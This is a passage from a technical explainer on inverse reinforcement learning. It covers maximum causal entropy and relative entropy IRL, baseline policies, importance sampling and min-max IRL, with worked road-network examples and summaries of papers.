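where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. These are the soft Bellman equations, and solving them is soft value iteration. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives ordinary value iteration, which finds optimal policies. With a discount factor γ below 1 multiplying the average in the first line, soft value iteration also converges to a unique solution when there is no last step.

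With θ = 1, the main road has Q = 1 and the pass has Q = 0. The driver takes the pass with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. If the penalty for a closed pass were 100 instead of 3, this probability would be practically zero.

The 2008 algorithm differs from the 2010 version only in that it averages exp(V) over the next states and then takes the logarithm, instead of averaging V itself. If an action has only one possible next state, the two give the same result, and exp(V) is the Z of the toll-road example. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as deterministic, so the change doesn't affect their taxi results.

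Label bias does not return, because the soft V, like Z, counts every continuation.

Some recent papers still overlook the difference between the two methods. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits the 2008 model with handling a random environment. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) presents the 2008 formula as the trajectory distribution of the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, which is true only when transitions are deterministic. In the pass example, that policy gives the three trips probabilities of 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, compared with 0.213, 0.785 and 0.002 in the table.

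In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two approaches on simulated games of pursuit. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. Each agent was rewarded or penalized for sharing a square with each of the others. The models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better than the 2008 approach across six versions of the game. The simulated agents followed optimal policies with randomly varying planning horizons, so the data didn't come from either model.

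### Running the algorithm

To see how the method works over more than one decision, suppose a driver who finds the pass closed can either wait, for a reward of −3, or take a detour, for −2. Inference runs backwards from the end of the trip:

1. Set V = 0 at the destination.
2. Compute Q for each action and then V for each state. At the closed pass, V = log(exp(−3) + exp(−2)) = −1.69. At the open pass, V = 3. At the start, the main road has Q = 1 and the pass has Q = ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1.69) = 0.66, so V = 1.54.
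3. Compute the probabilities exp(Q − V). The driver tries the pass with probability 0.415 and, on finding it closed, takes the detour with probability 0.73.

A forward pass then gives the gradient:

4. Start with a probability of 1 at the start, and split it among actions by the policy and among next states by the true odds. The driver meets a closed pass with probability 0.207, then takes the detour with probability 0.152 in total and waits with probability 0.056.
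5. Add up the features, weighted by these probabilities. The average reward is 0.585 × 1 + 0.207 × 3 − 0.152 × 2 − 0.056 × 3, or about 0.74.
6. Subtract this average from the expert's, move θ a small step in the direction of the difference, and return to step 1.

If the expert averages 0.9, the gradient is 0.16 and θ rises.

As in a deterministic environment, the search over θ can't get stuck at a false optimum. Gleave and Toyer note that the constrained problem is not convex in general, while the 2010 paper treats it as convex. The papers differ because they use different variables. The feature constraint is not linear in the separate probabilities π_t(a | s), because a trip's probability depends on the product of the choice probabilities along the way. The 2010 paper uses that product, taken over a whole history, as its variable, and the constraint is linear in it. The constraint is also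 linear in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state-action pair.

Gleave and Toyer also show that the gradient is the same as for maximum likelihood, as long as the transitions in the log occur with their true frequencies, which they may not in a short log. In the version without a detour, suppose a driver takes the pass on three trips out of ten and finds it open every time. The recorded average reward is 1.6, but no policy can average more than 1. Trying to match the recorded average would push θ towards infinity, and the model would predict that this driver never takes the pass.

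The 2010 paper avoids this by using the known odds to compute the expert's averages as well. The three trips over the pass then count as 0 each, the average is 0.7, and θ = log(7/3), about 0.85. This gives the pass a probability of 30%, as in the log.

### A game against nature

The earlier argument that maximum entropy gives the safest forecast also applies to the causal version. A forecaster announces a probability for every action in every state. An opponent, whom game theorists call nature, then picks any policy with feature expectation f̃. At each step, the forecaster sees the current state and loses −log of the probability they gave to the action that follows. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart, 2013) explains that, with base-2 logarithms, the total loss is the number of bits needed to record the actions in a code based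 on the forecast.

The theorem in the 2010 paper is that the MCE policy π* solves

min over π̂ of max over π of E_π[−Σ log π̂_t(a_t | s_t)]

where π̂ is the forecast and π is nature's choice. In other words, no other forecast has a smaller worst-case loss.

The proof adapts a short argument in Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. If the forecast is π*, the loss at each step is V − Q, and the total over a trip is

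Σ [V_t(s_t) − θ · f(s_t, a_t) − Σ p(s′ | s_t, a_t) V_{t+1}(s′)]

On average, the expected V subtracted at one step cancels the actual V at the next. This leaves an average log-loss of V_0(s_0) − θ · f̃, whichever policy nature picks. Because nature could pick π* itself, this loss equals the causal entropy of π*. If the forecaster makes any other forecast, nature can still pick π*, and the forecaster loses at least as much, because the true distribution always gives the lowest average log-loss.

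In the example with the detour, one driver might try the pass on 53% of trips and always take the detour when the pass is closed. Another might try it on 26% of trips and always wait when it is closed. Both average 0.74, so the MCE forecast's loss against either driver is 1.54 − 0.74, or 0.80.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The forecaster knows the transition probabilities. If nature used different ones, the V terms would not cancel.
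- Some policy can achieve the required feature averages, unlike the 1.6 in the short log.
- Every action has a positive probability. This excludes a driver who never takes the pass, unless the averages need to match only within a small tolerance.
- The forecaster predicts the actions in order, using only what has already happened.

*The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the principle more generally, as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Chen and Ziebart reverse the roles by taking the policy as known and estimating the transition probabilities.

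Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to adopt maximum entropy, and they warn that minimax reasoning has its own problems. A forecaster with good reason to think most drivers hate waiting could do better on average by using that knowledge.

### The same equations in economics

Economists derived nearly the same model in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare MCE IRL with dynamic discrete choice models, which Rust developed in the 1980s from Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices. In these models, each action a carries an extra reward ε(a) that only the driver sees. The driver always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so the choice looks random only to the observer.

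The equations coincide under these assumptions:

- The hidden reward simply adds to the visible one, giving r(s, a) + ε(a).
- The driver's past hidden rewards and actions affect today's hidden rewards only through the current state, and hidden rewards affect the next state only through the action taken.
- The hidden rewards are independent across actions and follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with mean zero and the same scale σ.

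The expected maximum of Q(s, a) + ε(a) over actions is then σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and the driver picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). With σ = 1 and a reward linear in the features, these formulas give the soft Bellman equations and the MCE policy.

The extreme value distribution is mainly a convenience, since normally distributed hidden rewards, for example, give no such formulas. Assuming that hidden rewards are independent over time is also restrictive. A driver with a lasting reason to prefer the pass, such as a friend who lives beside it, violates this assumption unless the state records the friend.

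In the economic model, entropy is the average hidden reward the driver collects. For the driver who takes the pass 27% of the time, the hidden reward of the pass averages −log 0.27, or 1.31, on the days they choose it. The hidden reward of the main road averages 0.31 on the other days. The average over all trips is 0.58, which equals the causal entropy. Rawat and Rust find this interpretation easier to justify than a direct taste for randomising, since it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own choices.

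Gleave and Toyer offer another interpretation, in which the randomness represents the driver's mistakes. We can't tell from the observed choices which interpretation is right, but the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to close the pass permanently. Closing it would raise the driver's average reward from 0.73 to 1 if the trips over the pass are mistakes, but lower it from 1.31 to 1 if the driver has hidden reasons for them.

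## How does a baseline policy restrict the search?

Maximum-entropy methods treat all trajectories, or all choices, as equally likely until the data show otherwise. But an observer often has other information. Traffic counts may show that most drivers in a city avoid toll roads, or a robot may already have a policy that partly works. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) proposed a method, RE-IRL, that starts from a baseline policy and departs from it only as far as the expert's feature averages require. The method was mainly intended to learn a reward without knowing the transition probabilities.

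### The formula and its penalty

Let π0 be the baseline policy and q(τ) the probability of trajectory τ for someone who follows it:

q(τ) = p(s0) × π0(a0 | s0) × p(s1 | s0, a0) × π0(a1 | s1) × …

All trajectories have the same number of steps, H. RE-IRL solves this problem:

minimise KL(P∥q) = Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/q(τ))

subject to |Σ P(τ) fi(τ) − f̃i| ≤ εi for every feature i, and Σ P(τ) = 1

The thresholds εi allow for the fact that f̃ is an average over a limited number of demonstrations.

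Each threshold sets two limits, because the model's average may not fall below f̃i − εi or rise above f̃i + εi. The lower limit gets a multiplier θi⁺ and the upper limit a multiplier θi⁻, neither of them negative. The average can't be at both limits at once, so at most one of the two multipliers is above zero. Writing θi for θi⁺ − θi⁻ therefore makes |θi| equal to θi⁺ + θi⁻, and the Lagrangian is

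J = KL(P∥q) − Σ θi (Σ P(τ) fi(τ) − f̃i) − Σ εi|θi| + η(Σ P(τ) − 1)

Setting its derivative to zero for each trajectory gives

log(P(τ)/q(τ)) + 1 − θ · f(τ) + η = 0

and, since the probabilities add up to one,

P(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ))

This is the MaxEnt formula with each trajectory's weight multiplied by its baseline probability, which is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus of log q(τ) to each trajectory's return. If the baseline never produces a trajectory, that trajectory has probability zero for every θ, however often the expert takes it. For instance, if every baseline trajectory pays at most one toll, no reweighting can bring the average to 1.2 tolls.

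Putting this P back into J leaves a function of θ alone, called the dual:

g(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ) − Σ εi|θi|

The first two terms are the average of log(P(τ)/q(τ)) over the demonstrations, so maximising g means maximising the likelihood with a penalty on large weights. Both log Z and |θi| are convex, so g is concave. For a nonzero weight, the slope is

∂g/∂θi = f̃i − Σ P(τ) fi(τ) − εi × sign(θi)

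A weight at zero stays there as long as the model's average for that feature is within εi of the expert's. The reward therefore excludes features on which the expert's data do not clearly differ from the baseline.

### How wide the thresholds are

Boularias and colleagues set εi with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If a feature's total can vary over a range Ri, the chance that the average of n demonstrations overshoots by more than

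εi = Ri × √(log(1/p) / 2n)

is at most p, and the same holds for undershooting. For Ri they take the feature's range in a single step times 1 + γ + … + γ^H. Their own formula contains a confidence level δ, equal to 1 − p here, although they later describe δ as the probability of error.

These thresholds are wide when demonstrations are few. For ten trips with zero to two tolls each and p = 0.1, ε is 0.68. With ten demonstrations of 40 steps and γ = 0.99, as in one of the paper's experiments, the discounted total of a yes-or-no feature has a range of about 34, and ε is about 11.5.

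The thresholds also limit the difference in return. If every average under P is within εi of f̃i, the expected return under P differs from θ · f̃ by at most Σ εi|θi|. The paper gives this as a bound on the difference between the expert's expected return and that of the policy extracted from P. But f̃ is the expert's recorded average, and the true average may differ from it by another εi, so the bound on the true difference is twice as large and holds only with high probability.

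A more important qualification is that the minimisation covers all distributions over trajectories, including those that no policy could produce because they change the odds of chance events. In the mountain-pass example, a baseline that picks each road half the time reproduces the 2008 prediction that the pass is nearly always open. When outcomes are random, RE-IRL therefore has the same bias towards gambles as MaxEnt IRL, and a policy extracted from P may not achieve the expected return under P.

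The repair is also the same. If P must come from a policy acting under the true odds, the transition probabilities in P and q cancel, and KL(P∥q) becomes the expected sum of log(π(a | s)/π0(a | s)) over the steps. The solution is then

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

Most of the later methods described below use this version.

### The baseline is not the expert

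RE-IRL minimizes the KL divergence from the learned distribution to the baseline policy's, as Osa and colleagues also state in their survey. Readers often assume that it minimizes the divergence between the learned policy and the expert, but the expert's demonstrations enter only through the averages f̃ in the constraints.

The learned reward is uninformative by itself when the baseline is too similar to the expert. If the baseline's averages are already within εi of the expert's, then P = q meets every constraint with a divergence of zero, the lowest possible value, and the solution is θ = 0. Using a perfect copy of the expert as the baseline would thus produce a reward of zero everywhere, even if the expert has strong preferences, because none of them distinguish the expert from the baseline. If an engineer then discarded the baseline and optimised the reward alone, every policy would score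 equally well.

A baseline near the expert helps if it stays in use alongside the reward. In the earlier example, the driver likes to pass a certain bakery, but the features record only minutes and traffic lights. A baseline fitted to other drivers on the same street may already pass the bakery often. RE-IRL reweights trajectories only by their features, so it preserves the baseline's proportions among trips with the same minutes and lights, whereas MaxEnt IRL would give those trips equal probability. A good baseline also helps when demonstrations are few and the thresholds are wide, because the learned behaviour then stays near the baseline. It also reduces the number of sampled trajectories needed, as explained below.

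### One log, three different rewards

In the toll-road example, three routes cross zero, one and two toll roads, and the expert averages 1.2 tolls. Suppose drivers in the city take these routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let this be the baseline, with ε = 0. Writing x for exp(θ), the weights are 0.7, 0.2x and 0.1x², and the average must satisfy

(0.2x + 0.2x²) / (0.7 + 0.2x + 0.1x²) = 1.2

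This simplifies to 2x² − x − 21 = 0, so x = 3.5 and θ = log 3.5 ≈ 1.25. The weights become 0.7, 0.7 and 1.225, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row below. The last row uses a city where most drivers already take the two-toll route.

| Baseline probabilities | Baseline average | θ | No tolls | One toll | Two tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
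| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.57 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The forecasts are fairly similar, with no probability changing by more than about 0.1. But the reward weight switches from indicating a strong preference for toll roads to indicating a dislike of them, even though the driver's log is the same. Each weight describes how this driver differs from someone who follows that baseline, so a reported weight means little unless the baseline is reported too.

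With the threshold of 0.68 for ten trips, the weight in the second row would fall from 1.25 to 0.25, and the model would average only 0.52 tolls. With a hundred trips, the weight would be 0.95.

More data can't identify the right baseline, because P stays the same if we multiply q(τ) by exp(c · f(τ)), rescale it to sum to one, and subtract c from θ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* that demonstrations do not separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without further assumptions.

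Taking logarithms in the policy formula above gives log π(a | s) − log π0(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), up to a temperature. Their method trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into actions step by step, to imitate the expert. The model provides the gradient of log π with respect to the action. Subtracting the gradient of log π0 gives the gradient of Q, so any change to π0 directly affects the result. They then recover V and the reward from Q in sequence, without repeatedly solving for a policy.

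Chen and colleagues tried two reference policies on three simulated walking and swimming robots. One was uniform. The other was a Gaussian distribution over actions, with its mean and spread set by a neural network that they initialised and froze without fitting it to the demonstrations. On Swimmer, the uniform reference led to a return of 285 and the Gaussian to 208, against 316 for the expert. On Hopper, the Gaussian did better, with 3,868 against 3,414, and the expert scored 4,098. On Walker2d, the uniform reference led to 4,933 and the Gaussian to 4,722, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the Gaussian's results. The choice of reference matters, but neither one was designed to resemble the expert, so we can't tell from these results how much a well-informed baseline would help.

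### Two methods with different reference distributions

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* places MaxEnt IRL and RE-IRL in one family. Suppose we solve the same problem with exact matching, but leave the baseline's choices out of q, so that only the environment remains:

q(τ) = p(s0) × p(s1 | s0, a0) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × …

The solution is the 2008 formula for random environments, including the transition probabilities. RE-IRL differs only in multiplying q by the baseline policy's action probabilities, π0(a0 | s0) × π0(a1 | s1) × …, so it keeps the solution as close as possible to the dynamics combined with a baseline policy, rather than to the dynamics alone as in MaxEnt IRL.

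If every trajectory has the same length H and every state offers the same m actions, a uniform baseline multiplies each trajectory's weight by the same factor, 1/m^H. Dividing by Z(θ) cancels this factor, so the two methods are equivalent.

They no longer agree when routes differ in length. In the small road network from the toll example, the free road involves one fork and each of the other two routes involves two. A driver who chooses uniformly at each fork takes the free road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. With this baseline, the average of 1.2 tolls gives θ ≈ 0.62, about twice the MaxEnt value. This is label bias again, because a baseline that is uniform at each fork favours routes with fewer forks.

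### Estimating the gradient without the transition probabilities

Computing the gradient requires the average of each feature under P, which depends on the transition probabilities. These probabilities are unknown for many robots, so Boularias and colleagues estimate the average from recorded trajectories.

Write q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ), where D(τ) is the product of the starting and transition probabilities and U(τ) is the product of the baseline's action probabilities. Someone then runs a sampling policy ν, which need not be the baseline, and records N trajectories. Each trajectory turns up with probability D(τ)ν(τ), where ν(τ) is the product of the sampling policy's action probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for having sampled from the wrong distribution by weighting each trajectory by its target probability divided by its sampling probability:

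P(τ) / (D(τ)ν(τ)) = D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / (Z(θ)D(τ)ν(τ))

= U(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / (Z(θ)ν(τ))

The unknown D(τ) appears above and below the line and cancels. Z(θ) is also unknown, but it is the same for every trajectory, so dividing by the sum of the weights removes it. This leaves

w(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × U(τ)/ν(τ)

Σ P(τ) fi(τ) ≈ Σ w(τ) fi(τ) / Σ w(τ)

where the sums on the right run over the N recorded trajectories. Subtracting the estimate and εi × sign(θi) from f̃i gives the gradient. One set of recordings serves for every θ, so fitting the weights requires no further driving.

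In the mountain-pass example, suppose someone who doesn't know the odds makes eight trips, four on the main road and four over the pass, and finds the pass open twice. The baseline and the sampling policy both choose each road half the time, so U(τ)/ν(τ) is 1. With θ = 1, each main-road trip has a weight of exp(1), each trip with the pass open has exp(3), and each trip with the pass closed has exp(−3). These three groups of trips make up 0.213, 0.785 and 0.002 of the total weight, the same probabilities that the formula gave when the odds were known. The odds still affect the answer through how often the pass was open in the sample.

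The same estimator works for MaxEnt IRL if 1 replaces U(τ), as *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out.

### Why long trajectories need so many samples

The ratio U(τ)/ν(τ) is a product with one factor per step, so it varies widely between trajectories when they are long. Suppose a driver passes 40 junctions and can turn left or right at each. Under the sampling policy, the driver picks either turn with equal probability, while under the target behaviour, the driver turns left 75% of the time. Each left turn then multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.5, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.5.

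A common measure of a weighted set's effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the average squared weight, when the weights average 1. Here the average squared weight is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25 per step, so for the whole trajectory it is 1.25⁴⁰, or about 7,500. By this measure, 10,000 recorded trajectories are equivalent to about 1.3 trajectories drawn from the target.

This measure is probably too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL(target∥sampler)), provided that the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary too much under the target. They used coin-tossing examples of this kind to show that the variance can greatly overestimate the number needed. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that both counts are necessary, each for a different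 class of functions being averaged. For the 40 junctions, the KL divergence is about 5.2 and its exponential is about 190. But the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3, so the theorem gives the number of samples only to within a factor of about twenty in either direction.

With 40 junctions, more than half of the target's trajectories have at least 30 left turns, but only about 11 in 10,000 of the sampled trajectories do. Those few account for more than half of the weight in the estimate. Doubling the number of junctions to 80 would raise the exponential of the KL divergence from about 190 to about 35,000.

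When the sampling policy is the baseline, the target is P, and the divergence in this rule is KL(P∥q), which RE-IRL minimises. A baseline close to the required behaviour therefore needs far fewer recordings. If no such baseline exists, the sampler can be improved during learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a later method, guided cost learning, which does this by optimising the sampling policy for the current reward.

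### The racetrack, the grid and the ball in a cup

Boularias and colleagues tested RE-IRL on three tasks. They sampled with a uniform policy on the first two and don't name the sampling policy for the third. They don't specify the baseline policy for any of the three tasks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the baseline as uninformed, which in effect leads to a uniform distribution over trajectories.

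The first task was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, each a combination of position and velocity. The driver could speed up or slow down along either axis or do nothing. These actions worked 90% of the time at low speed but 20% at high speed. Reaching the finish line gave a reward of 5, and each attempt to leave the track gave a penalty of 1. Every IRL method received ten demonstrations of 40 steps and three features: one for the finish line, one for leaving the track, and one that was always 1.

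RE-IRL competed with three other methods:

- Model-based MaxEnt IRL, which used transition probabilities estimated from uniformly sampled trajectories.
- Maximum-margin planning with a reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the exact planner.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copied the expert's most common action in nearby states.

To compare only the rewards, Boularias and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each learned reward with the true transition probabilities. RE-IRL and MaxEnt IRL both learned rewards close to the expert's, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Maximum-margin planning did worse because its inner learner needed many more samples. The classifier also became optimal, but only after 100 demonstrations. MaxEnt IRL had an advantage on this task because it was given the list of possible next states and had to estimate only the success rates.

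The second task was a 50-by-50 grid with a reward of 1 in the upper-right corner. About a third of the other cells, chosen at random, had a reward of -1, and the rest had a reward of 0. Moves succeeded 70% of the time, and each trajectory started in a random cell and lasted 100 steps. With ten demonstrations and only ten sampled trajectories, RE-IRL learned a reward similar to the true one. The policies from MaxEnt IRL had an average return of zero because its estimated model was too inaccurate for it to learn the high reward at the goal.

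Ten random walks are far too few to estimate long products of weights accurately, so the method probably succeeds on the grid for a simpler reason. Random walks seldom reach a corner of a grid with 2,500 cells, while the expert goes there every time. If one of the features marks the goal, the gradient raises that feature's weight almost regardless of how the samples are weighted. This is enough to find the goal, so success on the grid hardly tests the estimator.

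If the baseline was uniform, RE-IRL and MaxEnt IRL fit the same model on both tasks, because all trajectories had equal length. In that case, the grid result shows that reweighting samples can beat planning with a bad model of the environment, but not whether an informative baseline helps. An informative baseline might even have lowered the scores, because the tests kept the reward but discarded the baseline.

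The third task used a children's toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human movements by motion capture and used ten as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed, then used them to start a local policy search. They used 29 features, including positions, speeds and whether the ball was in the cup, and repeated each for ten time windows, giving 290 in all. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a 100% success rate in simulation, averaged over three runs. The sample-based version of maximum-margin planning needed more trajectories. This is the most realistic of the three tasks because the movement is continuous and the dynamics are hard to model. But one of the features was the success criterion, and the search began near movements that almost worked.

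### Learning only the difference from a prior policy

A reward that describes only departures from the baseline doesn't capture the expert's full preferences, but it is useful to someone who wants to adjust a working policy. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that runs a prior policy while a person watches and takes over whenever they dislike what it is doing. The method assumes that the prior policy is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for some unknown reward r, and that the person's reward is r + θR · fR. It learns only the second term, called the residual reward.

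The gradient for θR is the usual difference, the residual features in the person's segments minus those the current policy produces in a simulator. The policy update needs no knowledge of r either. A maximum-entropy policy satisfies log π0(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the prior policy's own action probabilities already contain what the update needs from r. With all temperatures set to 1, the new policy is

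π(a | s) ∝ π0(a | s) exp(QR(s, a))

where QR is the value of the residual reward, computed by soft value iteration with π0 as the reference. This is the policy version of RE-IRL from earlier in the section, with the prior policy as its baseline.

In a highway simulator, the prior policy changed lanes freely to make progress, and the person was told to keep right. MEREQ needed an average of 654 samples of human control before the person intervened less than 5% of the time. MaxEnt IRL needed 1,270 when it started from the prior policy and 2,482 when it started from a random one. For a real robot arm pushing a wine bottle, which the person wanted it to push near the base, the averages were 423, 564 and 879. Each average is from only three trials, and for the bottle the 95% intervals of the two best methods just touch. The tasks also suited MEREQ, because the person wanted the prior policy's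 goal plus one extra preference, and the designers had supplied a feature for that preference.

*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) treats a more general problem, where the target is ωr plus a specified extra reward. The weight ω sets how much the prior policy's goal counts. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a prior reward instead of a prior policy, and learns a correction to it from people's preferences between behaviours. The network that computes the correction also takes the prior reward as an input.

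Peters, one of the inventors of RE-IRL, returned to a related idea fifteen years later. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, a paper he co-wrote, fine-tuned pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They first train a small policy by behavioural cloning and then define the reward as

r(s, a) = α(log π_clone(a | s) − log p(a | s))

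where p is a uniform prior and α a scale. If the clone is optimal for some true reward, this expression equals that reward plus terms that don't change the optimal policy. The clone's network is built to return to the uniform prior in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is zero. Demonstrated actions earn a positive reward, and other actions in familiar states a negative one. A separate KL penalty holds the policy near the clone during fine-tuning, and the robot carries out the average of the actions chosen by pi-0.5 and the small policy.

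The method reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. On one of these, threading, pi-0.5 alone succeeded 14% of the time and the fine-tuned version 92%. The success rate on the sixth, a long assembly task, hardly improved. On a real robot pushing a cube along a track, the method achieved nearly perfect results after less than half an hour of practice, while pi-0.5 trained on a similar amount of extra demonstration data succeeded about 50% of the time.

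Scherer and colleagues also tried having the small policy learn only a correction to pi-0.5's actions. The resulting reward distinguished expert actions from others much less sharply. They attribute this to the correction mostly capturing pi-0.5's approximation errors instead of the demonstrated behaviour.

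## In what sense is the learned policy close to the expert?

Fitting the learned behaviour to the expert's log keeps it close to the expert rather than to a baseline. Maximum likelihood measures this fit with a separate KL divergence, which compares the learned behaviour with the expert's instead of the baseline's.

### Likelihood as a divergence from the expert

Let P_E(τ) be the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of a model P is

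Σ P_E(τ) log P(τ) = −H(P_E) − KL(P_E∥P)

The expert's entropy H(P_E) does not depend on θ, so raising the likelihood is the same as lowering KL(P_E∥P). When working from a real log, we replace P_E with the share of logged trips that follow each trajectory.

The search covers only the policies that some reward in the class can produce, and the closest of these may still be far from the expert. In the toll-road example, two logs of ten trips led to the same model. In the first log, two trips used no toll roads, four used one and four used two, and the log's divergence from the model is 0.013. In the second, eight trips used one toll road and two used two. Its divergence is 0.57, and changing the weight on the toll count would not reduce it.

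RE-IRL with exact matching involves both kinds of closeness. Its solution P is the closest distribution to the baseline q among those with the expert's averages. It is also the closest to P_E among the distributions of the form q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ))/Z(θ). The two divergences add up:

KL(P_E∥q) = KL(P_E∥P) + KL(P∥q)

For the second log and a uniform baseline, this is 0.598 = 0.568 + 0.030. The baseline term is small even though the model fits this driver badly.

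When outcomes are random, the transition probabilities cancel as they did for the baseline, leaving

KL(P_E∥P) = E_E[Σ KL(π_E(· | s_t) ∥ π(· | s_t))]

where the sum runs over time steps and π(· | s) is the distribution over actions in state s. The divergence therefore compares choices only in states that the expert visits. Behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood minimises the same quantity, but over whatever policies its model can represent.

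### How far the expert falls short

We can also write MCE IRL as a game. With an entropy weight β, which has been 1 so far, the problem is

min over θ of max over π of E_π[θ · f(τ)] + βH(π) − θ · f̃

where H(π) is the causal entropy. The inner maximisation finds the soft-optimal policy for θ, and the outer one looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of that policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this min-max IRL. They show that, with unlimited data, the shortfall is a KL divergence:

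V_0(θ) − (E_E[θ · f(τ)] + βH(π_E)) = β KL(P_E∥P)

Here V_0(θ) is the highest attainable sum of expected reward and weighted entropy. In the mountain-pass example, where the main road earns 1 and the pass earns 0 on average, V_0 is log(e + 1), or 1.31, if θ and β are both 1. A driver who takes each road half the time earns 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, for a total of 1.19, which is 0.12 below V_0. The model takes the pass 27% of the time, and the KL divergence from the driver to the model is also 0.12.

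The expert's entropy does not depend on the reward. The excess min-max loss (the loss minus the lowest loss achievable by any reward in the class) therefore equals β times the excess KL divergence. With unlimited data, min-max IRL and maximum likelihood yield the same rewards.

### Where random outcomes separate the two

On a finite log, the two methods still coincide if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is random, their losses for a single trip differ by a sum of luck terms, one per step. Each term is the value of the state the driver reached minus the expected value of the next state. These terms average to zero under the true transition probabilities, but rarely do in a short log.

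Take the driver who goes over the pass on three trips out of ten and finds it open every time. Each of those arrivals is worth 3θ instead of the expected 0, so the average luck is 0.9θ. With β = 1, the losses are

min-max: log(exp(θ) + 1) − 1.6θ

negative log-likelihood: log(exp(θ) + 1) − 0.7θ

The min-max IRL loss keeps falling as θ grows because it treats the driver's good luck as part of the driver's behavior. The maximum-likelihood loss depends only on the driver's choice and is lowest at θ = log(7/3), the same weight that the 2010 paper's method gives using the known odds.

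But the maximum-likelihood loss can be non-convex when outcomes are random. The min-max loss is always convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example where the likelihood loss is not convex, retold here as a drive. One road from the start leads to junction y, and a second leads to junction x or y with equal probability. At each junction, one exit earns a reward, θx at x and θy at y, and the other earns nothing. In the only recorded trip, the driver took the second road, arrived at y and chose the exit with the reward.

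| θx | θy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, and a convex function can't be higher there than at both ends. Convexity fails because of junction x, whose value affects how likely the driver was to choose the uncertain road. The trip never reached x, so no later term in the likelihood cancels that effect. Without convexity, a search for the best weights could stop at a local optimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random environments can be both practical to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

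### How fast the excess shrinks

Earlier guarantees for IRL had the excess loss shrinking like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and grew with the square of the trajectory length. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for min-max IRL. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the excess KL divergence is at most

(1/β) × (d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²))

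B is an upper bound on the norm of a trajectory's feature vector, and λ is the smallest curvature of the loss at the best weights. The effective dimension d* measures the spread of the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature of the loss at those weights. If the environment is deterministic and some reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, d* equals β times the number of features. Variation in the feature totals caused by randomness in the environment makes d* larger.

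The theorem has several conditions:

- The reward is linear in a fixed set of bounded features, and the length of θ has a limit.
- The demonstrations are independent and have a fixed number of steps.
- The learner can compute soft-optimal policies, which cloning does not require.
- The entropy weight is positive, and every change in θ changes the behaviour. The proof can drop the second part by ignoring combinations of weights that have no effect.
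- There are enough demonstrations to bring the estimate near the best weights. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.1, this takes about 1,500 trips even in the toll example. A second version of the theorem has no minimum, but its bound is looser.

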